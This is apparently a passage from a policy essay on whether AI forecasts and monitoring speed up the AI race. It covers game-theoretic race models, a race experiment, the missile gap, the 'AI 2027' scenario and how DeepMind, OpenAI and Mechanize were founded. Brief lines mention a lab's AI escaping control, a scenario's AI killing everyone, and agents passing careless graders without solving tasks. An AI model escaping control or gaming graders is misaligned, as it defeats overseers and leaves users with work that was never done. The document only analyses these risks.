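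- the existing stock of AI computing is worth $1,150 billion, the sum of the four companies' spending in 2025 and 2026;
- the speed of progress grows with compute to the power of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's model of algorithmic research.

The report then increases the stock of computing power by 0.87%, which makes progress 0.39% faster for half a year and brings powerful AI about 17 hours sooner. The gain stops growing after six months because the money would have come by then anyway.

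The result depends a lot on where the money goes. If all $10 billion went to one lab that had $50 billion of computing for research, the lab would have 20% more computing and progress 8.5% faster, gaining about 16 days over the six months. But a lab that could use so much money well would have little trouble raising it without the report. And if chips are scarce, some of those the lab buys would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so their progress would slow.

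Critics can reply that today's spending is the wrong comparison, because early money speeds up a neglected field much more. Under the same assumptions, if a report brings another $100 million six months early to a field with only $1 billion of computing, the field gains about eight days. That is more than ten times the gain in the first example, for a hundredth of the money. Language models were once such a field, when GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, and the early backers of AI labs may have mattered for this reason. The field may later lose some of the eight days if the early money uses up the easiest improvements.

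By this reasoning, one more chart of progress in language models is unlikely to attract enough investment to bring powerful AI noticeably closer. But the first chart to show that a cheap, obscure method is improving quickly could multiply that method's funding, so a monitoring organization would have more reason to hesitate before publishing it.

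## How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

News of a rival's progress can alarm a lab or government, or reassure one that finds itself far ahead. Economists and political scientists have built several models of how racers respond, and their results differ on whether this information makes a race more dangerous. The effect depends largely on what the racers can do with the information.

### A race with one winner

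*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

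Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader keeps safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes if

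s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e.

So the leader can keep its safety level no higher than d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger. It has no reason to go lower, because reducing safety once it is sure of winning only makes disaster more likely.

Suppose e is 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the leader keeps safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (half of 0.6). With a lead of only 0.05, the leader keeps safety at 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The follower loses in both cases, but the leader cuts safety much further when its lead is small because the follower might otherwise overtake it.

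### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. With no information, teams don't know even their own capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, everyone knows everyone's. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and µ, so a large µ means that teams can gain relatively little by cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

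| Enmity e | Range µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A race is always safest when no team knows where it stands. Cutting safety a little then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, and it makes the team's AI more dangerous if it does win.

Under private information, teams that know they are weak cut safety. The winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, because otherwise the stronger and more careful team wins. Under public information, teams cut safety when they know they are close, however capable they are. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², but the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is 4. It is safer in the third row, where enmity is low and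 cutting corners helps a lot, because a team that knows it is clearly behind would rather lose than take the risk.

More teams make public information more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 23% in the second row becomes 45%.

Labs know roughly how good their own models are, so a monitor that publishes everyone's scores moves the labs from private to public information, which in this model can raise or lower the danger. Timeline forecasts and research on scaling can move labs out of the no-information case, which is the safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They would have learned how hard it was from a convincing trend line relating computing power to ability. Critics who accept the model should therefore worry more about forecasts than about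 leaderboards, at least for readers who don't already have such trend lines of their own.

In the model, teams trade safety for a better chance of winning, but the trade doesn't change when anyone finishes. The results therefore bear on how dangerous a race is and only indirectly on acceleration.

### How much a small lead matters

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the better score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result partly a matter of luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' scores, the first side wins with probability

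e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its score. A side whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

If two rivals are equally capable and one cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by about mx/4, and winning instead of losing is worth its enmity times the safety level. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by x/2, because it wins half the time and its AI is then more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, the rivals take full precautions when m is 2, but keep safety at 0.37 when m is 6 and at 0.11 when m is 20.

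In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, public information is less dangerous than private information when the race's decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information. The warning that publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous thus applies only to highly decisive races.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low early in a technology's development, when effort may lead nowhere, and higher once the route is clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long a bomb would take. AI now looks more like the bomb effort of 1942 in one respect, because more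 computing power predictably produces better models. But a lead in AI has often been temporary, as when Google DeepMind's public models caught up with those of its rivals.

Racers' beliefs about m matter as much as its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. A monitor's smooth curve could have this effect even if no competitors appear on the chart, because readers may conclude that whoever spends slightly more will win.

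In a summary for an online forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that low decisiveness could explain why top AI labs publish their results and still invest in safety. The labs' behavior is weak evidence for the model, because labs also have customers and regulators who would punish an accident, and the model leaves both out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their extended model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. This suits AI better, because a lagging lab's system could also escape control. Weak teams become more careful, since their precautions matter even if they lose. But each team now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to leave the work to the other, as countries are tempted to leave cuts in carbon emissions to others. This temptation reduces safety more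 than the weak teams' added care increases it. In the no-information case, with enmity at 0.9, weighting both teams' safety equally lowers each team's safety by up to 45%.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

Racers in these models choose only once and can't make a deal, whereas real labs can watch each other and adjust. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that such an agreement was hard to enforce.

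*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and danger rises as the leading model gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms can keep to speed g as long as each would respond to cheating by racing. But if new models stay hidden for a time L, a firm that cheats by racing at full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If g is 0.5 and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

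When the danger is low, the firms race no matter how quickly they can detect cheating. When it is high, they can sustain the slower pace no matter how long detection takes. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if they detect cheating quickly enough, so information about rivals makes the race safer. Fudenberg and Koh mention evaluators embedded in labs, such as METR's, as one way to speed up detection.

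Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good, without knowing whether the other is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, better monitoring means a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops early. An immediate stop by both becomes stable again only if detection is faster still.

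Openness goes much further in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs decide how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, and Gan measures the benefit by V, the fall in total risk (the hazard rate added up over time) from one more month of delay. If one rule bound all the labs, they would do best to slow down until V fell to the monthly discount rate r. A lab racing N − 1 others stops slowing much sooner, at

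V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it causes. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is 8.25%, or 33 times what it would be under a common rule.

In Gan's model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the parameter κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model helps explain why labs might race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they will.

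If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and each lab's research moves everyone closer to the shared danger. The threshold falls back to r, and the labs slow down as they would under a common rule. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because labs publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

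Monitors mostly publish scores, so they can't claim this benefit. A lab that sees a rival's score learns that it is behind but not how to catch up, so the contest continues. Scores may even intensify the contest by helping customers see who is ahead, which would raise κ.

### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that racers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how 338 people behaved when paired online as rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's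 currency.

A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers planned to test whether participants played more safely when the maximum was 90% instead of 60%, and whether their general attitude to risk predicted their choices. They found neither effect. They then searched for patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onward. When the companies were level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next.

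The result in the paper's title is weaker. After both companies had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

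Both companies could always see each other's progress, so the experiment can't show how that information affects their behavior. A follow-up could test this by hiding the rival's position from half the pairs. The setbacks also hurt only the company that took the risk, whereas the models are about disasters that harm everyone. Still, if the strongest result holds up, labs may react more to evidence that a competitor is taking poor precautions than to its capability score. A monitor that reports a lab's poor precautions to shame it might then give rivals an excuse to weaken their own.

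### What public trend data add

Monitors publish to everyone on the same day, whereas a spy informs only one side. But how much readers learn depends on what they already know. A frontier lab can test a competitor's new model as soon as it is on sale, so OpenAI probably learns little about Anthropic's products from METR's chart of time horizons that it couldn't find out itself. Governments have fewer people who can run such tests, so public data may change their beliefs more.

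Labs know least about each other's unreleased models. METR's report on Anthropic was unusual because it showed rivals how much the company's progress had sped up. In a race with no prospect of agreement, that gives rivals a reason to hurry. But labs would also need this kind of information to hold each other to a slower pace, which Amodei had called for in September with support from Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The case for publishing such a finding is therefore stronger when labs are seriously negotiating limits.

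Public data can also mislead labs about the gap between them. A chart of released models can make two labs look level even if one has a far better model in internal use. Labs that see it may then think the race is closer than it is, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that belief alone would make them cut safety.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States badly overestimated the strength of its rival in the arms race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would conclude they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States sped up instead of giving in, and in 1960 John F. Kennedy made the "missile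 gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By 1961 the US government had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with 40 in the United States.

President Eisenhower had long had reason to doubt the gap. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. Satellite photographs later settled the question. The episode is a good argument for independent monitors, because the Soviet Union gained from exaggerating its strength, the Air Force gained from believing it, and the people who knew better could not say so. A trusted outside count might have corrected the mistake years earlier.

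Better intelligence didn't stop the build-up, however, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. By then the build-up clearly had other motives too, and programs that had started partly because of a false estimate had acquired budgets and supporters. A later correction may not undo the harm, as with investments based on a forecast that was too early.

Revealing the true gap also carried risks. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States was in nuclear weapons. Some historians think this humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. Khrushchev took a risk, whereas a follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives up when everyone knows it is far behind.

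Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as one of four illustrations:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear program set off no race | The United States wrongly believed it was behind in missiles and built faster |
| Public information | Sputnik pushed the United States to launch a satellite within four months | Most states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing |

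The cases fit the model, but they can't test it because there is only one hand-picked example for each combination. The missile gap fits only loosely, because the United States mainly responded by building more weapons, whereas teams in the model cut safety.

### "AI 2027" and the race with China

Some critics think *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, encourages the race it describes. In the scenario, a Chinese company trails the leading American lab by a few months, and China steals one of the lab's models. A reader who believes the story will think that the rivals are close, that a small lead could decide the outcome, and that losing would be terrible. In the models above, these beliefs make public information dangerous.

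In a broader criticism quoted by Reboot, Saffron Huang wrote that the forecasters' credentials create the illusion that such a future is basically inevitable. She also thought the forecasters gave too little weight to international coordination, which is central to discussions of climate change. Her interviewer compared the scenario to military war games. The interviewer said that analysts who start by assuming a country wants to escalate interpret everything it does as confirmation, and that their response then drives a real escalation.

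Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the scenario's website that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and added in a footnote that they hope it won't come true. The plot supports this, since in the "race" ending the Americans fear China so much that they keep going with an AI they have reason to distrust, and it kills everyone. Kokotajlo told Huang that policy proposals would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to asking a few powerful people to use their influence.

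Huang asked why the scenario couldn't have waited until the proposals were ready. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 report in which Kokotajlo and others called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check on them. The report came 15 months after the scenario, which was late if the scenario did encourage racing.

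The authors' intentions for *AI 2027* don't show how readers reacted to it. Marcus notes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it. In a May 2025 interview, Vance wondered whether China would stop if the United States paused. But he had already told a summit in Paris that February, before the scenario came out, that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His remarks are therefore poor evidence that *AI 2027* persuaded anyone to favor racing.

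The idea of a race with China also had richer promoters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued against AI safety regulation, saying the greatest risk was Chinese dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay openly urged the United States to keep its lead, so the charge of encouraging a race fits that essay much better than *AI 2027*.

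*AI 2027* could still have made a warning about China more credible than the companies could. Officials can dismiss a company's warning as lobbying, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns and had no product to sell. In the scenario's hopeful ending, the United States slows down, survives and effectively controls a world government, while the Chinese leadership gives way to protests at home. Even this ending could lead a reader in Washington to conclude that slowing down is safe only for a country that is already well ahead.

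Researchers could measure this effect experimentally by giving some policy staff the full scenario, others a version without China, and a third group nothing. They could then ask all three groups whether they would support a negotiated slowdown or more spending to win the race.

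## Early singularity forecasts and the founding of AI labs

A forecast can prompt new competitors to join the race to develop AI, as well as alarm existing ones. Critics who worry about this often cite the "singularity" writers, who predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence and that the world would then change faster than people could foresee. Some of their readers later founded or funded DeepMind and OpenAI.

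### How the early forecasters reached their dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain, then worked out when people could afford one. He started with the retina, whose job scientists understand fairly well. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he reckoned that a retina checks a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes

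1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which makes 10^14. From the trend in hardware prices, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

Scaling up by size is a crude way to estimate the brain's computing power, but with exponential growth, even a large error moves the forecast date only slightly. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he expected a $10,000 computer to reach this by about 2020 or 2030. His 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, was much too optimistic. It estimated that brains were a million times more powerful than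 computers and concluded that the gap could close in ten years, which would have required computers to double in power every six months.

Hardware reached the 10^13 target early. At the end of 2009, the AI researcher Shane Legg noted in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10^13 operations per second when multiplying matrices. Nobody could make that PC think like a person. Moravec's figure covers only running a mind, and training one takes far more computing. At 10^14 operations per second, training GPT-4 would take over 6,000 years.

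In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the same hardware trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that human competitiveness made the singularity impossible to prevent, but that the people who start it can influence how it goes. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to build AI even if they fear it.

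The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the largest audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges take them for people. He later dated the singularity to 2045. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that the 2029 date so alarmed people at Stanford that they held a conference about it. That date now looks cautious, since Jones and Bergen found in 2025 that judges in five-minute chats picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil did worse on medicine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, notes that he claimed in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

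Eliezer Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, at first wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible because he assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would work out what was right and do it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build such a mind. Within a few years he had decided that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and he turned to making AI safe, a change the New Statesman (2025) mentions in a hostile review that calls him unserious. By the time he met the founders of DeepMind, he had been warning about AI for years. In 2022, according to TIME (2023), he put humanity's chances of survival at 0%, and he has since called for a complete halt to AI development.

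### From Kurzweil's book to DeepMind

The documented links between these writers and the labs differ in what the forecast or warning did:

| Forecast or warning | Who responded | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 1999 book | Shane Legg, later of DeepMind | Changed a career |
| Singularity Summit of 2010 | DeepMind's founders and Peter Thiel | Made an introduction that led to money |
| Kurzweil's later work | Google | Got its author a job |
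| Warnings about superintelligence | OpenAI's founders and donors | Helped to motivate them and supplied money |

Legg's case is the clearest. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he formed his views around 2001 after reading a book by Kurzweil. It persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would become more valuable, so people would look for them. Finding them would make computing power and data more valuable too and attract more investment. Legg calculated that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected that to lead to AGI.

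TIME reports that Legg took the forecast seriously enough to leave software engineering for a doctorate in AI, which he began in 2003. He had already worked for Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build AGI, so Kurzweil may have strengthened an existing interest. Founders often embellish their stories afterwards, but Legg's account dates from before he had a company to promote. In the 2009 post, he wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025 for the past ten years.

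In that post Legg also gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as his average, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who later became research director of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, objected in the comments that equally expert people disagreed, so Legg needed a good reason to be that confident. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted his sample might be biased. By 2011 he had widened his range and put the 90% point at 2050. The fastest supercomputer reached about 10^18 operations per second in 2022, two years later than he had forecast.

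Legg took the danger of AI seriously but rejected the Singularity Institute's remedy. In 2009 he argued that a single, centrally coordinated project to build provably safe AGI was almost certain to fail, and that it would be better to fund several promising teams and make the leading design as safe as possible. Goertzel, an adviser to the institute, dismissed more of the warning. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he explained why he didn't accept the institute's view, and he continued his own AI project. The institute couldn't control what people concluded from the idea that AGI was coming, even as it spread that idea.

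Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. They needed money when few people were interested in AI. The investor Peter Thiel was already funding Yudkowsky's institute and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, and that his August 2010 talk was an "alibi" for meeting Thiel. A year earlier, Thiel had told the summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long.

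*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis, who had played chess at a very high level as a boy, had learned that Thiel loved the game and planned to use it to get his attention. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, 70% of the £2 million that Hodson says DeepMind ended up raising. Yudkowsky only made the introduction. Hassabis was already pursuing Thiel and might have reached him some other way, but it would have been harder to find another investor who thought AGI was coming too slowly.

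Later investors in DeepMind included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worries about AI. His fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in replies to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. People sometimes mistakenly list him with Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers.

### Kurzweil at Google

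Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. By his account, he had asked Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, to invest in a company based on his latest book, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google. His team later helped build Gmail's suggested replies.

It is hard to argue that this changed Google's direction. Google had started its deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson writes that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. It seems more likely that Page hired Kurzweil because he already agreed with him.

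### Warnings and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk came to worry about superintelligence partly because Hassabis warned him about it. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch at SpaceX around 2012, at which Musk explained his plan to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis said the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't considered that danger. The warning soon led him to invest in DeepMind, which was trying to build superintelligence, so that he could be closer to the technology.

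Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for at least $600 million, which ended whatever influence Musk had as an investor. In July 2015 he argued with Page about whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had started OpenAI.

In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). In a May email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit, he told Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Vinge had reached the same conclusion earlier, though Altman may or may not have got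 it from him.

Warnings therefore influenced OpenAI's founding more than any timeline forecast did. They gave the founders a reason to start a nonprofit lab and donors a reason to support one when hardly anyone expected profits. The founders also had other motives. Musk was angry about losing DeepMind to Google, which he and Altman both distrusted. Thiel, who had backed Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, was also among OpenAI's first backers.

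In February 2023 Altman tweeted that nobody had sped up AGI more than Yudkowsky, and suggested that this could one day earn Yudkowsky a Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a repost of a press article, says one could read this as trolling. But Altman also said specifically that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and, as The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also notes, had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

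Altman witnessed the decision about OpenAI first-hand, but he didn't explain what Yudkowsky contributed. His claim about DeepMind is second-hand but agrees with what Metz and colleagues found. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anybody else goes well beyond the evidence, which for DeepMind shows only an introduction. Altman also had an interest in making this claim, since a critic who helped create the labs is easier to dismiss.

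### What the people involved think now

Yudkowsky has said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation, because he thought it showed that humanity would not rise to the occasion. In 2021 he blamed Musk, writing that the launch of OpenAI had wrecked an early spirit of cooperation and that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage. Some members of the AI safety community blame Yudkowsky as well, saying that his main achievement was to interest people in AI and help DeepMind and OpenAI get started. Others reply that without these labs, financial firms or companies like Facebook would have led the field, with less concern for safety.

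Legg is more relaxed about DeepMind's record. He told Patel that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, perhaps "a bit", but that much of the progress would have happened soon anyway, because researchers about to publish often find that someone else has had a similar idea. He also credited DeepMind with making AGI safety more respectable.

According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Their plan worked best if they could stay ahead and choose their own pace. But starting a careful lab has not stopped others from starting rivals. OpenAI exists partly because Musk lost his share of DeepMind, and Anthropic because researchers left OpenAI over its direction. In June 2026, Hassabis said that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", and worried about a "race to the bottom"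 among the labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### Whether the labs would have come anyway

The researchers behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition owed little to singularity forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the team, was already championing neural networks when Wright interviewed him in 1983, ten years before Vinge's essay (Wright 2026). Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought Legg's forecast "pretty crazy", Legg told TIME, and changed their minds only in 2023.

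Their method became practical largely because demand for video games had produced fast graphics cards. Hinton's team trained AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in less than a week on two of these cards. Legg's 2009 post mentioned a paper in which such cards sped up the training of deep networks about a hundredfold. Someone would probably have tried this on a large set of images within a few years even if DeepMind had not existed.

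Once deep learning worked, large companies didn't need forecasts to persuade them to invest. The Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million, and Hinton responded by holding an auction. DeepMind soon dropped out, followed by Microsoft, and Google won at $44 million. Google paid nearly 20 times as much for three researchers as Thiel and his firm had invested in DeepMind two years earlier. Their money may have mattered a great deal in 2010, but if DeepMind had failed to raise it, a similar company could probably have found investors by 2013. This suggests that losing the investment would have delayed one lab by perhaps three years, and the field by much less.

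Hassabis might have founded an AI company without Legg or the summit. According to Hodson, Hassabis was already planning in 1997 to build a program that could beat the best human Go player. DeepMind's AlphaGo did this in 2016, about ten years sooner than most experts had predicted. But other groups were training neural networks to play Go by 2014, so DeepMind probably sped up the field by far less than ten years.

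The argument that the warnings sped up AI development is stronger for OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI did the most to scale it up and sell it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google rushed out a competing chatbot. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly for some time. But the warnings were only one of several necessary causes. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, came from Hinton's laboratory, and Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 was a commercial investment.

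Gwern, a writer on AI scaling, sees GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that the world Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil predicted had arrived. If so, the forecasters were right that growing computing power would make AI work. That makes it harder to blame them for the result, because cheaper chips would have attracted builders even without the forecasts. The forecasts may still have brought the first builders in a few years early.

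Forecasts and warnings also brought in the first safety researchers. Legg recalled that recruiting them was difficult. DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared damaging his career. Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others, there would probably have been fewer safety researchers, and the labs might have started work on safety years later.

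But some of the safety researchers' work made AI more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI agents with human judgments of which behavior was better. They were trying to make AI follow human wishes, and OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. We therefore can't tell whether the warnings did more good than harm just by counting the people they recruited into safety and the people who founded labs.

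### Comparing them with today's forecasters

This history is a biased sample. Many thousands of people read Kurzweil, but people study the readers who founded labs rather than those who decided to stay out of AI or gave money to prevent a disaster. The history shows that a forecast can change who builds AI, but not how often this happens or what the average effect is.

The field is also far larger now. In 2010 one believer could supply most of a leading lab's first funding with £1.4 million, a sum that would hardly matter to a frontier lab today. Anyone now able to start such a lab has already heard that AGI may be near, so a monitor's forecast is unlikely to influence them the way Kurzweil's book influenced Legg.

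The founding of OpenAI is a closer parallel, because its founders thought they were responding to a danger. Legg said in 2011 that public awareness of AI risk was too low but "could well be a double edged sword", since companies or governments that panicked in secret might start an arms race. A monitor that reports rapid, dangerous progress at one lab could still persuade a wealthy reader or a government to build a rival lab. This would be less likely if the report also gave readers something else to support, such as verified limits on every lab.

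A forecast may most strongly affect the people who spend years producing it. Legg was a forecaster before he co-founded DeepMind, and researchers similarly left Epoch AI to start Mechanize.

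## Forecasting researchers who left to automate work: the Mechanize case

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil forecast AI progress at Epoch AI before they announced Mechanize on April 17, 2025. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and was its associate director when he apologized, three months before the announcement, for the secrecy around FrontierMath. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so".

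Mechanize wanted to accelerate AI development, whereas most monitors would regard any acceleration they cause as a side effect. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that they would make simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", and that they hoped to achieve this as soon as possible.

### From start-up to Google

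Mechanize started with software engineering, where a program can check much of the work. It compares each task to a take-home test for a job applicant. A task consists of a prompt, an environment in which the model can build a complex solution, and a grader that scores the result. Labs use the tasks to measure or train models. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, calls the grading the actual product. A careless grader is harmful because an agent that can pass without solving the problem will learn to do so.

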